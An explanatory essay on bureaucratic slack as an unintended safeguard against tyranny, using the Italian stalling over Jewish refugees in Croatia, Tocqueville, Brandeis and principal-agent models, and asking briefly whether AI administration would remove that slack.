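# Bureaucratic slack as an unintended safeguard against tyranny

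## What is bureaucratic slack, and how could it protect anyone?

Bureaucratic slack is the gap between what a ruler or government orders and what its officials carry out. Officials forget, delay, misread their instructions, save themselves effort, and now and then quietly work against their superiors. Most writers on administration treat the gap as a defect because it wastes money and frustrates elected governments as well as despots. An older argument, dating back at least to the 1830s, is that the gap also protects people, because a ruler who has to act through thousands of others cannot impose everything he wants. If governments give these officials' work to artificial intelligence (AI), that protection might disappear.

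### An order that officials let die

In 1941 Germany and Italy broke up Yugoslavia, and a fascist movement, the Ustaša, took power in a new Croatian state. Several thousand Jews fled from its killings into the part of Croatia that the Italian army occupied. In August 1942 a German diplomat in Rome asked the Italian government to let Germany and Croatia deport these refugees to the east. He privately told Italian officials that this meant the refugees' elimination. Mussolini wrote *nulla osta* ("no objection") on the memorandum and initialled it.

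The Foreign Ministry passed the decision to hand over the refugees to the army at the end of August, without a timetable. The officials who handled the file had agreed to stall, and General Mario Roatta, who commanded the Italian army in Croatia, shared their view. After six drafts, his staff replied that the handover would be difficult because the refugees were few and lived scattered among Jews whose handover nobody had requested. They added that giving the refugees up would ruin the army's reputation in the Balkans. In October the staff asked for criteria to decide who counted as a Croatian Jew. The ministry's guidelines were deliberately loose. Long residence in the zone, a relative there or a house there could all support a claim to Italian citizenship, so every case needed its own investigation. When the Germans pressed harder, the Italians interned all the refugees and presented this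 as the first step towards handing them over. The transfer was still pending when Italy surrendered in September 1943. The Germans caught 204 people who had stayed behind in the camp, mostly old or sick, and sent them to Auschwitz. Most of the others escaped to areas held by Yugoslav partisans, and about 2,200 of the 2,661 people on the Italian list survived the war.

Hughes (1990), in *Something good*, describes plain disobedience, in which Mussolini agreed to the German request and a handful of diplomats and generals refused to carry it out. Sarfatti (1998), in *Fascist Italy and German Jews in south‐eastern France in July 1943*, disputes this. On his reading, *nulla osta* meant that Mussolini had no objection himself and left the choice to the authorities in charge, who then declined to decide. An Italian colonel later testified that he had heard from Roatta's successor that Mussolini,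 in March 1943, complained of German pressure and told the general to make whatever excuses he liked. If that is right, Mussolini had by then joined in evading his own order.

Italian officials did not always stall. Sarfatti records that in March 1942 the Italian authorities in Pristina, in Kosovo, handed fifty-one Jewish refugees to the Germans, who killed them at once. In July 1943 the chief of police in Rome told his inspector in Nice to give up the German Jews in Italian-occupied France, and Sarfatti believes the inspector had begun to comply when Mussolini fell from power ten days later. The Croatian case therefore shows that officials can let a murderous order lapse, but it is much weaker evidence that they usually will, or even that the order was firm.

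### The vocabulary

Economists and political scientists call the person or body that gives orders the principal, and the one who carries them out the agent. In government, the principal is usually a ruler, a cabinet or a legislature, and the agents are officials. The same relation exists in any workplace. Suppose the parents' committee of a school, as principal, tells the cook, its agent, to serve a fresh vegetable every day. If the cook serves one on only three days out of five, the two missed days are slack, whether the reason was a late delivery, a broken stove or a lack of effort by the cook.

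Shirking means putting less effort into an order than the principal wants. The cook shirks when he opens a tin because peeling carrots takes an hour. Sabotage means working to make an order fail while appearing to serve it. The cook commits sabotage when he boils the carrots to mush so that the children send them back and the committee gives up. Roatta's staff were saboteurs in this sense, because they said they were ready to obey while raising more and more questions. *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, by the political scientists Brehm and Gates, treats the three activities in its title as the basic options of any public employee.

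Drift takes longer, and it requires a rule that stays in force after its makers have turned to other things. Bureaucratic drift happens when an agency moves policy away from what the coalition that passed the law agreed. After two years, for example, the cook is counting chips as a vegetable. Coalitional drift happens when policy changes because later politicians want something different from those who passed the law. The parents elect a new committee, which cares only about the price of lunch, and the cook obediently stops buying vegetables. The distinction matters for any claim about protection, because an official who sticks to an old law under a new government disobeys the people now in office by staying loyal to those who wrote the law.

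### Tocqueville's townships and Brandeis's friction

In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described slack in the town governments of New England. A state legislature could vote a tax, but each township's own collector gathered it, whereas in France the central government lent its collector to the commune. The state could also require every town to have a school, but the town built, funded and supervised it. The township acted as the government's agent, and its residents elected its chief officers every year.

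Tocqueville thought this arrangement helped protect Americans from tyranny. He feared the power of the majority in a democracy, and he thought the American majority already had the tastes of a despot. But it had few officials of its own. It had to rely on "agents, over whom it frequently has no control" to carry out its decrees, and it could not supervise them constantly. A law would therefore never affect everyone in the same way at the same moment. He called the townships and counties "concealed break-waters" against waves of popular feeling, and held that even if the majority passed an oppressive law, the way it was carried out would still protect people's liberty. He warned that if a people already used to centralised administration founded a democratic republic, the despotism would be worse than under any monarchy in Europe.

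In this passage, Tocqueville infers the protection from the structure of government and does not name an oppressive law that a township blunted. The townships had no right to disobey. He notes that town officers who failed to draw up the list of voters were guilty of a misdemeanour. But the officers were distant from the state government, and they were secure from it because it had not appointed them. No constitution-maker created the townships to frustrate bad laws. By his account, the towns existed before the states had authority over them, and they gave up part of their independence rather than receiving it from the states.

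Ninety years later, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court defended another kind of friction. *Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned a postmaster whom the president had dismissed without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft ruled for the president. Bailey notes in *Myers v. US* that five other justices joined Taft and three dissented. Brandeis, one of the three, argued that the framers of 1787 had separated the powers of government to prevent arbitrary rule, not to promote efficiency. In his view, they accepted that three branches sharing power would create friction, and they intended it "to save the people from autocracy". Some present-day legal scholars defend friction in government on similar grounds.

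Brandeis and Tocqueville described different mechanisms, though people often cite both for the idea that a government which works less smoothly is safer to live under. Brandeis meant a deliberately designed check, set down in a written text. Officials and courts can cite it, and a ruler who wants to remove it has to repeal it, win a lawsuit or break the law in public. Tocqueville's breakwater was a by-product, and no citizen could sue to keep the town constable slow. It can vanish without anyone deciding to abolish it, because better roads, better records or a larger central staff will erode it while everyone involved sees the change as good management.

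In practice the mechanisms overlap, as in the postmaster's case. A rule that the president needs the Senate's consent to dismiss an official is a designed check, and it gives the official some room to drag his feet. In the second volume of his book, Tocqueville made much the same observation about aristocratic Europe, where many officials owed their position to birth and the government could not "make or unmake them in an instant". He counted this as a further guarantee of private independence and proposed elected local officers as the democratic substitute.

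Slack differs from open refusal because it works by concealment or ambiguity. An official who refuses an order to his superior's face, or resigns, leaves it undone for the moment, but the superior learns of this at once and can find a replacement. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union of the early twentieth century, understood the difference. In These Times' *Slacking Workers of the World Unite* sums up the union's advice as shirking for those who could not strike. Concealment can fail, though. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, tells of an official in Vichy France named Ernst, whose superiors sent him to Dachau when he could not explain why the actions to intern Jews in his district had failed.

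A ministry with no money, or a police force with too few men, also leaves orders undone, however willing its staff. Slack as defined above includes this shortfall, but an argument about protection has to treat it separately, because a ruler can fix it with a larger budget and because it hinders vaccination campaigns as well as massacres. It is hard to separate from other kinds of slack in the historical record. Roatta's staff, for example, said that the army controlled only a few places in much of its zone, which was true, but they also used it as an excuse.

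### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for slack as a safeguard that AI could remove has this form:

1. Rulers need officials to carry out what they order.
2. Officials comply imperfectly.
3. The imperfection falls on abusive orders, often enough and heavily enough to matter.
4. AI administration, meaning government work in which AI systems take or carry out decisions that officials used to handle, would remove the imperfection.

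If all four premises hold, AI administration would remove a protection that people have had by accident. The premises need quite different kinds of evidence, and some are more secure than others.

Few people would dispute that rulers need officials. Tocqueville wrote that no sovereign of former ages, however absolute, had tried to administer a great empire without intermediaries, and that lack of information and a defective administration would soon have stopped any who did. How many officials a ruler needs depends on the abuse. A ruler needs a tax office to plunder a whole country but only a few loyal men to murder a rival. Tocqueville saw this in Rome, whose emperors were terrible to the few people within their reach but left most of their subjects alone. If he was right, slack does far more to limit how many people are oppressed than how cruelly they are treated.

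Brehm and Gates study imperfect compliance in organisations using formal models and computer simulations, which they compare with surveys, observational studies and administrative records of public employees at work. Research of this kind can show how much effort officials give and who influences it. But its subjects are American federal, state and local employees under elected government, who do not risk being sent to Dachau for a poor result. Evidence about officials who serve a tyrant has to come from archives, so it is skewed towards the cases that somebody recorded.

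The argument depends mainly on selective non-compliance, meaning that slack is greater for abusive orders than for useful ones. Slack spread evenly over all orders would deprive citizens of pensions and clean water as readily as it spared them persecution. Stories of individual rescuers cannot show that non-compliance was selective. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Théophile Larue* describes a Paris policeman who warned his Jewish neighbours of the great round-up of July 1942 and arranged their escape, but it also notes that many French police actively took part in the deportations. Totals are more informative. The curator of an exhibition on the round-up told the news agency AFP, in remarks that Yated Ne'eman printed, that many policemen had leaked the plan the day before, and that the Germans had hoped for 27,427 arrests but got 13,152, slightly under half.

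Even with these figures, nobody can say how many people escaped because a policeman talked. Some would have fled on rumour alone, or had moved since the police drew up their lists. The same force still arrested more than 13,000 people. To measure what slack contributed, a historian would have to compare places whose administrations received similar orders but obeyed them to different degrees, and then check whether the less obedient ones also neglected their ordinary duties.

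The claim that AI administration would remove this slack is a forecast, so historical records cannot settle it. The relevant evidence comes from tests of whether AI systems carry out what a principal ordered and meant, and from agencies that have already automated decisions or begun to use machines to supervise their staff. The forecast could be wrong because governments might keep people in the positions where refusal matters, or because AI systems might carry out orders unreliably, in which case slack would survive in a new form. That new form would be less reassuring than human slack, because a policeman who leaks a list has usually understood what it is for, whereas a software error is as likely to add a name as to drop one.

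## Why do officials not do exactly as they are told?

Scholars have studied imperfect compliance mostly in ordinary administration, such as jobs programmes and traffic stops. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, reported the best-known complaint about it in *Presidential Power* (1960). In 1952 Truman predicted that General Dwight Eisenhower, as president, would sit at the desk telling people to do this and do that, and nothing would happen. Poor Eisenhower would find that the job was not at all like the army. Even when nobody is conspiring against a president, his orders compete with the laws, budgets, habits and opinions of the people who receive them, and he has little time to find out what became of each one. Armies also comply imperfectly, as General Roatta's staff showed in Croatia.

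### What a superior cannot see

Economists trace much of the problem to two gaps in the principal's knowledge. One is hidden action, which occurs when the principal cannot watch the agent work and sees only the result, which also depends on other things. A school committee, for example, may learn that the children left their carrots without knowing whether the cook deliberately overcooked the carrots or the supplier sent old ones. If the committee punishes every bad lunch, it will sometimes punish a cook who did his best, but accepting every excuse will encourage more of them.

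Hidden information is anything relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not. It may be about the task. Rome, for example, depended on the army for the facts when Roatta's staff reported that the refugees lived scattered among other Jews. It may also be about the agent's motives. Some people enter public service because they care about a policy and others because they want a salary and an easy job, and an interviewer cannot reliably tell them apart. A principal who hires the committed ones gets more effort, but they also have their own reasons to resist an order they think is wrong.

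A principal needs officials who know more than he does, so he cannot close the gap in knowledge by hiring people who know less. An official who has spent ten years on harbour finance can mislead a minister about harbours, but can also stop him from wasting money on one. Legislatures have the same difficulty with the agencies they create, which makes bureaucratic drift possible.

### When does it pay to obey?

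These gaps produce disobedience when an official expects to lose less by ignoring an order than by obeying it. Suppose an order would take him 10 units of effort, and his superior would impose a penalty equivalent to 50 units if he were caught ignoring it. He obeys if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the effort, so the probability of detection must be at least 10/50, or 20%.

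Now suppose that he also dislikes the order itself, and that carrying it out would trouble him as much as 20 units of effort. Obeying costs him 30 in all, so detection must reach 30/50, or 60%. A superior who used to check one task in five has to check three in five, or else raise the penalty from 50 to 150. Writing *c* for the effort, *d* for the dislike and *F* for the penalty, the official obeys if the detection probability *p* satisfies

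*p* ≥ (*c* + *d*) / *F*.

| The official's view of the order | Total cost of obeying | Detection needed, with a penalty of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes it by 10 | 0 | none |
| Does not care | 10 | 20% |
| Dislikes it by 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Dislikes it by 45 | 55 | impossible (110%) |

When the level of checking is between 20% and 60%, this official carries out the orders he does not mind and evades the one he dislikes by 20. Moderate supervision alone therefore produces selective slack. He neglects both kinds of order with less checking and obeys both with more. But the model sorts orders by how much the official dislikes them, whatever his reason. A policeman who despises a minority would evade an order to protect it at the same level of checking.

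Obedience is harder to enforce when the superior sees only results and not what the official did. Suppose the superior wrongly punishes an obedient official with probability *q*. The official is then motivated only by the difference between *p*, the risk of punishment if he disobeys, and *q*, so the condition becomes *p* − *q* ≥ (*c* + *d*) / *F*. If *q* is 10%, the two thresholds for *p* rise to 30% and 70%. If the superior punishes half his staff at random, *p* equals *q* and the threat of punishment gives them no reason to obey.

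Harsh penalties help the ruler as long as he punishes the officials who actually disobeyed. With a penalty of 500 instead of 50, the official who dislikes the order by 20 obeys once the chance of detection reaches 6%. Findings from American welfare offices, where a supervisor can do little worse than write a bad report, may therefore overstate how much slack survives under a tyrant. Electronic monitoring raises the chance of detection by making each check cheaper.

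### Orders that pass through many hands

A ruler rarely speaks to the person who will carry out his order. He tells a minister, who tells a director, and so on down to a clerk or a constable. In the 1960s Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson each analysed how orders weaken as they pass through layers of officials, an effect known as control loss. Each official has to interpret the order and fit it to local conditions, and he may change it slightly to suit his own aims before passing it on.

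Losses compound as an order passes down through the layers of a bureaucracy. If each layer passes on 90% of what it received, 81% of the order remains after two layers, 73% after three and 53% after six. Almost half is lost after six layers, although no official departed from his instructions by more than a tenth. The result depends heavily on how much each layer passes on. After six layers, 74% remains if each passes on 95%, but only 26% if each passes on 80%.

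Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), concluded that the people at the top have less control over an organisation as it grows. In the same year, Williamson used the loss of control accumulated across layers to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Removing layers can reduce this loss, but it also weakens supervision. If every superior directs five people, it takes six layers below the top to reach 15,625 front-line staff. If every superior directs twenty-five, it takes three, which would preserve 73% of an order if each layer passed on 90%. But a superior with five times as many subordinates can check each of them only a fifth as often. One who used to check 60% of their work would now check 12%, which in the small model is too little to get even an indifferent official to make the effort. Three layers transmit orders better than six layers at 90% only if each still passes on more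 than 81%.

Information also becomes less accurate as it moves up the hierarchy. A clerk who has not finished a task reports good progress, his director summarises a dozen such reports as satisfactory, and the ruler may know less about the slack in his service than anyone who works there.

The 90% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the multiplication only works if officials at every level do less than they are told. Officials who hope for promotion may do more, and if six layers each add 10%, the result is 177% of the original order. Long chains can therefore intensify persecution as well as soften it, depending on what the people at each level want and fear. Excesses and shortfalls can also cancel out, and a ruler can bypass all six layers by sending an inspector.

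We have to look at the individuals in the chain to learn which of these happens. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, defend this approach against research that treats an agency as a single actor. They argue that mechanisms are clearer and easier to verify one person at a time, but acknowledge that it is hard to work out a whole agency's performance from many relations between one superior and one subordinate. Multiplying by 0.9 gives an estimate of that performance but ignores the individuals.

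### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Many programmes also need the consent of bodies that have no authority over one another. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) follows one such programme in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, meant to create permanent jobs for minorities there by building a hangar and a terminal and leasing the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local actors seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky judged the causes to be "of a prosaic and everyday character".

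*EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) describes several of those causes. The projects had to be financially sound and also had to employ people who often lacked the skills for the planned jobs. These people needed training, which brought in the Department of Labor. Each additional agency and objective meant more decisions that somebody had to agree on. The EDA assigned a special task force of mostly young staff to speed things up, but the agency's Washington staff apparently did not share its urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that the task force made any difference.

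Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each has a 99% chance of success, the chances are independent, and a single failure stops the programme, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If each has a 95% chance, the overall chance is about 3%, and it drops below 50% at the fourteenth agreement. For a 90% chance overall, each agreement would need about a 99.85% chance. On these assumptions, a programme can fail even though every participant is nearly certain to cooperate.

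The political scientist Elinor Bowen objected to the two main assumptions, that agreements are independent and that one refusal ends a project. A city council that has approved the site has a reason to approve the road leading to it, and other bodies may join a project they expect to succeed. Officials also normally persist after a first refusal. If each agreement has a 95% chance on any one attempt and the sponsors can make two independent attempts, the chance of securing each one rises to 99.75% and the chance of securing all 70 rises from 3% to about 84%. Sponsors can also negotiate several clearances as one package. Ten packages, each with a 95% chance, would all succeed about 60% of the time even without a second attempt.

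Alexander (1989) went further in *Improbable Implementation*. After testing how sensitive the result was and reviewing the evidence behind the probabilities, he concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis. In his view, the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies, and success may require organisations to depend on each other. The arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how often programmes fail, but it does explain why a programme can stall when nobody opposes it, and how much depends on whether someone keeps pushing for it.

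The second attempt Bowen describes makes slack a less reliable safeguard against tyranny. A ruler who cares about an order will ask again, so the many clearances delay it more often than they defeat it. Delay can still save lives, as it did for the Jewish refugees in Croatia, but the same paperwork might have saved far fewer people if the Italian government had lasted another two years.

Oakland also shows how hard it is to judge afterwards whether an order failed. Pressman and Wildavsky considered the EDA's work there a failure, apart from a small health centre. Miernyk notes that the agency had spent more than $26 million on fifty-three projects by the end of 1972. The mayor, John Reading, protested in a letter to the *New York Times* that a new terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. Miernyk could not settle the dispute, because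 the regular employment figures covered five counties. Unemployment across that area rose from 5.0% to 5.7% between 1965 and 1972, but one can infer almost nothing from this about a few projects in one city.

Even if the mayor was wrong, slack did not cause the whole shortfall in jobs. Miernyk thought Oakland was a very difficult target with a low chance of success, since many of its unemployed young people had left school without basic skills. Officials could have built everything on time and still disappointed Washington. Historians who find that a tyrant's scheme achieved little face the same problem of telling slack from the effects of a bad plan.

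### What Brehm and Gates found

In the detection model, officials work because someone might catch them if they did not. John Brehm and Scott Gates examined this model and concluded that it explains little of what public employees do.

Brehm and Gates (1994), in *When Supervision Fails to Induce Compliance*, complained that most studies of supervision concentrate on the supervisor and give too little attention to the subordinate. Their model includes the motives and capabilities of both, and extends the usual principal-agent approach to reflect the political nature of public agencies.

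In the small model, subordinates' motives limit a supervisor's control more than his own diligence does. In one example, he has ten subordinates and time to check 20% of each one's work. Five like the work enough to do it unwatched, three are indifferent, and two dislike it by 20 on the model's scale. If he spreads his checks evenly, the first eight work and the last two do not. He could get all ten to work by leaving the five enthusiasts unchecked and concentrating on the two who object, but only if he knows who they are, and those two have reason to hide it. If four of the ten dislike the work, he cannot get all ten to work however he divides his time, because those four alone need more checking than he can do.

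The 1997 book *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* tests this reasoning against evidence. It presents formal models and computer simulations, then examines federal employees, social workers and police officers, whose jobs differ in how easily a superior can watch them. A federal clerk may work in the same building as her supervisor, while a patrol officer spends the shift in a car.

Brehm and Gates found that these employees generally worked hard, and that their supervisors' coercive powers had little to do with it. Their effort depended instead on the nature of the jobs they had signed up for, their fellow employees and the public they dealt with. A review in *Choice* summarised the motives as "functional" and "solidary" preferences: commitment to the job and its public importance, professional standards, and colleagues' expectations. In the small model's terms, most of these officials had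 a *d* below zero, meaning that they liked the work enough to do much of it unwatched.

On this evidence, shirking is much less common than jokes about civil servants imply. The extent of sabotage is harder to judge because saboteurs try to look obedient. An observer in a patrol car can time an officer's coffee breaks, but will not easily notice that the officer has worded a report so that the case will collapse. Few employees would admit to sabotage in a survey either, so any count of it is more likely to be too low than too high.

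Colleagues have influence partly because they see what a supervisor misses. *Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2008) drew on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, and on a special survey of workers at more than 300 worksites in 14 companies. Most workers said they could detect a colleague who shirked, and many said they would speak to the person or report the behaviour to a supervisor. The 14 companies paid group incentives, so a lazy colleague cost the others money, which is rarely true in a government office. People also tend to overstate in surveys what they would do.

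Peer pressure can strengthen an order or weaken it. The official in the earlier example, who dislikes an order by 20, needs a 60% risk of detection before he obeys. If his colleagues despise shirkers, and their contempt would hurt him as much as 15 units of effort, the threshold drops to 30%. If they would despise him just as much for carrying out the order, it rises to 90%. An isolated objector in a zealous office faces the first kind of pressure, and the Italian officials who agreed among themselves to stall over the refugees faced the second. A group of officials can therefore switch rather suddenly from obedience to evasion, or the reverse.

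*Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable* (Charness and Levine, 2004) found that retaliation against an employer seemed more acceptable to respondents when it consisted of leaving something undone than when it took a positive act. Resisting an unjust order is different from retaliation, but if the same attitude applies, colleagues will forgive an official who leaves a file in a drawer more readily than one who forges it, and slack will mostly take the form of omissions. That would protect people from orders that need somebody to act, such as an arrest, but hurt those who depend on an official to act for them, such as applicants for exit visas.

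Not all of the evidence fits the emphasis on officials' own preferences. Worden, in *Situational and Attitudinal Explanations of Police Behavior*, examined the common assumption that officers' attitudes and values shape what they do on the street, and found that attitudes explained their conduct poorly. The circumstances of an encounter affected whether officers made an arrest, but had only modest effects on their choice among informal responses. Worden's result does not flatly contradict the evidence for the role of preferences, since commitment to the job and the expectations of colleagues differ from an individual officer's opinions. But it weakens the hope that private distaste will stop an official from carrying out an abusive order, because an officer who disapproves of a round-up may still make the arrests.

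If effort depends more on commitment than on fear, a government can also create slack it does not want. In *Federal government employees are not ok*, Moynihan describes a depleted and demoralised American federal workforce whose accounts of whether it can deliver differ sharply from the assurances of President Trump's appointees. He quotes the researcher Elizabeth Linos, who holds that when engagement collapses, performance does too. This slack affects whatever work the demoralised staff are doing, whether useful or abusive.

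### Discretion at the front line

Michael Lipsky explained in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) why even willing officials depart from what their superiors intended. He studied public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have more cases than time, and their instructions conflict or leave gaps, because nobody can write down in advance what to do about every family or every street fight. They cope by inventing routines. Lipsky argued that these routines and the officials' decisions together effectively become the policy.

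A benefits clerk with forty applicants waiting and time for twenty-five has to choose whom to see. If she deals with the simple cases first, people with complicated cases wait longest, although no minister decided that they should. More detailed rules do not necessarily reduce this discretion. A traffic officer enforcing a long traffic code cannot stop every driver who breaks it, so each additional rule gives him another reason to stop whomever he chooses.

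Williams (1980), in *The Implementation Perspective*, described much the same situation from the manager's side. He argued that policy should centre on the point where services reach people, because how much those people benefit depends more on the capacity of local organisations than on the big decisions of legislatures and agency heads.

An official exercises discretion when she makes a choice that the rules leave to her, which is part of her job. Slack begins when she departs from what the rules require. In practice the two overlap, because an official who wants to evade an order will look for discretion that can conceal the evasion. The Italian Foreign Ministry deliberately created such discretion by issuing loose guidelines on who counted as a Croatian Jew, which let an officer delay a deportation for months by investigating conscientiously. A hostile officer could have used the same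 vague guidelines to reject every claim quickly.

### Whose wishes set the standard

Nearly all of this research measures officials against what their principal wanted. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), which set out a framework for the field, makes this standard explicit. It treats implementation as beginning only after earlier decisions have set the goals, and it quotes a definition under which researchers ask whether an organisation can carry out its "stated objectives". That definition does not cover whether the objectives should be carried out. Williams comes closest to a different standard when he looks at the benefits people receive, but he was writing about social services, which exist to benefit their users.

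The researchers had good reason to count slack as a loss under elected governments. When an elected legislature funds jobs in Oakland, officials who let the project die have overruled the voters. The researchers' terms "shirking", "sabotage" and "control loss" reflect that judgement.

The formulas would be the same for a deportation order. Six layers at 90% would leave 53% of it, and a chain of 70 agreements at 95% each would give it a 3% chance at the first attempt, which is still far too great a risk for the intended victims. Motive makes no difference in the small model either. An official who stalls because he thinks the order is murderous and one who stalls on a jobs programme because he does not want minorities to have the jobs can both have a *d* of 20.

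## When does disobedience help citizens, and when does it harm them?

Whether disobedience helps citizens depends on what the orders would have done to them, so a test of slack as a safeguard has to count the useful orders that officials disobey as well as the abusive ones.

### Adding up the orders

Even a tyrant's officials repair roads and pay pensions. Suppose that each useful order brings citizens some benefit, that each abusive one does them some harm, and that officials carry out only a share of each kind, which we can call their compliance. Then

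net effect = (useful orders × compliance × benefit) − (abusive orders × compliance × harm).

Suppose a bad ruler issues 80 useful orders, each giving citizens 1 unit of benefit, and 20 abusive ones, each doing 6 units of harm. If officials obey every order, citizens gain 80 and lose 120, a net loss of 40. If a decent ruler issues 95 useful orders and 5 abusive ones, full obedience gives citizens a net gain of 65. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much it matters which orders officials obey.

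| How officials comply | Bad ruler | Decent ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully with everything | −40 | 65 |
| 60% with everything | −24 | 39 |
| 90% with useful orders, 40% with abusive ones | +24 | 73.5 |
| 50% with useful orders, 90% with abusive ones | −68 | 20.5 |

If officials carry out 60% of useful orders and 60% of abusive ones, this uniform slack removes 40% of a bad ruler's damage and 40% of a decent ruler's benefit, but it can't turn a harmful ruler into a beneficial one, or the reverse. People who had to choose between this slack and full obedience before they knew which ruler they would get should choose the slack only if they put the chance of a bad one above about 62%. Under either ruler, citizens are better off than they would be with full obedience if officials carry out 90% of useful orders and 40% of abusive ones, and worse off if officials carry out 50% of useful orders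 and 90% of abusive ones.

The better the ruler, the more selective officials must be for their disobedience to help citizens. Under the bad ruler, each percentage point of neglected useful orders lowers the net benefit to citizens by 0.8, and each point of neglected abusive orders raises it by 1.2. Citizens can therefore be better off than under full obedience even if officials neglect useful orders somewhat more than abusive ones. For example, 60% compliance with useful orders and 70% with abusive ones gives −36, compared with −40 under full obedience. Under the decent ruler, the loss per point is 0.95 and the gain is 0.3, so officials must neglect abusive orders more than three times as much as useful ones for citizens to benefit. Compliance of 90% with useful orders and 70% with abusive ones gives 64.5, slightly less than the 65 from full obedience. A separate objection is that nobody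 elected officials to choose which orders to carry out.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough new roads could cancel out a massacre. Readers who reject that trade will care mostly about the abusive orders. The formula also assumes that carrying out half an order has half the effect. That is roughly true of a round-up, where everyone the police miss is spared, but half a bridge is useless. When useful projects must be finished to have value and abuses harm people one at a time, uniform slack does more damage than the table implies.

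Officials can also over-comply, which means doing more than the ruler ordered, usually to win favour or avoid suspicion. Chinese officials did this when they took too much grain from the villages during the Great Leap Forward. If the bad ruler's officials carry out 90% of his useful orders but 130% of the abuse he ordered, the result is −84, more than twice as bad as plain obedience. An official is most likely to overshoot on something his ruler counts, such as arrests. If the ruler compares districts, meeting the quota may not keep an official safe, because he does not know what officials elsewhere will report. A ruler who expects slack makes this worse by ordering 150 arrests to get 100, because an obedient official will make all 150.

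### Conscience and acquaintance

Citizens need officials who do dull, useful work when nobody is watching and hold back when an order is cruel, and a conscientious official might do both. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) argues that we have to rely largely on people's internalised standards and their pride in what they do. Brehm and Gates found that American public employees mostly work hard without much coercion, which supports the idea that conscientious officials will do useful work unwatched. It is little evidence that they will hold back from cruel orders, and Worden's finding that police officers' attitudes explained their conduct poorly counts against that. Pride in one's work can also help an abusive ruler, since a proud clerk will want his deportation list to be accurate.

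An official with several superiors has more freedom to follow his conscience. The same article criticizes principal-agent theory for assuming one principal with clear instructions, when a modern police department may face both a mayor who wants lower crime figures and minority groups who demand an end to racial profiling and brutality. An officer who cannot satisfy both can choose which demand to neglect and cite the other as his reason.

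An official who lives among the people he governs sees what an order does to them and has to face them afterwards. Théophile Larue, the Paris policeman, warned neighbours. But personal ties lead an official to spare the people he knows, whatever the order. He may excuse a cousin from a fair tax as readily as from an unjust arrest, and he has no such reason to help a stranger. Refugees and despised minorities are often the people least likely to have friends or relatives among officials.

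### Fear of the next government

Fear usually makes officials obey, but they may also fear that the next government will punish them for carrying out illegal orders. The ruler can promise them impunity only while he is in power. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that the ruler will fall, and a 50% chance that the next government would then punish him for an illegal act, with a penalty of 100. His expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100, or 20. In the small model of supervision, this has the same effect as disliking the order by 20, so the ruler has to raise the chance of detection from 20% to 60% to make him obey. This slack doesn't depend on the official's conscience, and it is selective because the expected penalty applies only to illegal orders.

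Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, built a game-theoretic model around this fear. A ruler chooses a policy, which may be legal or illegal. His police and soldiers then decide simultaneously how much effort to put into it. He cares both about the policy and about how energetically they carry it out. If the policy is illegal, an official who puts in effort *e* receives

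*P*(*e*) − *T*(*ē*) × *K*(*e*),

apart from whatever he thinks of the policy itself. *P* is his ordinary reward for working, net of the trouble it takes. *K* is the later penalty, which grows with his own part in the crime. *T* is the probability that he will have to pay it, and it falls as the average effort of all officials, *ē*, rises, because a ruler whose forces repress vigorously is more likely to survive. For a legal policy the penalty term disappears, so officials always work harder on legal orders. The ruler may therefore prefer a legal policy that they carry out well to an illegal one, closer to his wishes, that they carry out badly.

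The ruler in this model anticipates the foot-dragging. If the law allows nearly as much as he wants, he keeps to it and never gives the illegal order. If it allows much less, he breaks it and accepts lower effort from his officials. The simple formula above misses the orders he decides not to give, because it holds his orders fixed. If rulers do think this way, counts of disobeyed orders will understate the protection that slack provides, because some of it comes from orders that were never given. The lack of any record of these orders also makes the claim hard to test.

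Each official's risk depends on what the others do. If everyone cracks down hard, the ruler probably survives and no one is punished. If most hold back, he probably falls, and the few who cracked down hard risk punishment. The same officials, under the same laws, can therefore end up doing either. In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into legal orders and either 1.876 or 0.592 into illegal ones. The chance of punishment, calculated from their equations, is about 3% when everyone works hard and about 84% when everyone holds back, so in both cases each official is better off doing what the others do.

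The ruler in the example loses one unit for every unit of distance between the policy and his ideal, and gains one for every unit of effort by his officials. Their effort is 2 if he obeys the law. If he breaks it, their effort is 1.876 if they work hard regardless and 0.592 if they hold back. He will therefore obey if the legal limit is within 2 − 1.876 = 0.124 of his ideal when he expects them to work hard, or within 2 − 0.592 = 1.408 when he expects them to hold back. Suppose his ideal policy is at 3 and the legal limit is at 1.8. Obeying gives him 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1.876 he would get from imposing his ideal if the officials work hard, but more than the 0.592 he would get if they hold back. The officials' expectations about one another account for more than 90% of the range in which the law restrains him. Dragu and Polborn picked the numbers to show that this can happen,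 and other numbers would give a different share.

Officials can restrain a ruler even if they tolerate some lawbreaking. In a variant of the example, they accept policies up to 2 and hold back beyond that. The ruler then chooses 2, which gives him a payoff of 0.876, slightly more than he would get by staying within the law. He still breaks the law, but goes much less far than he would like.

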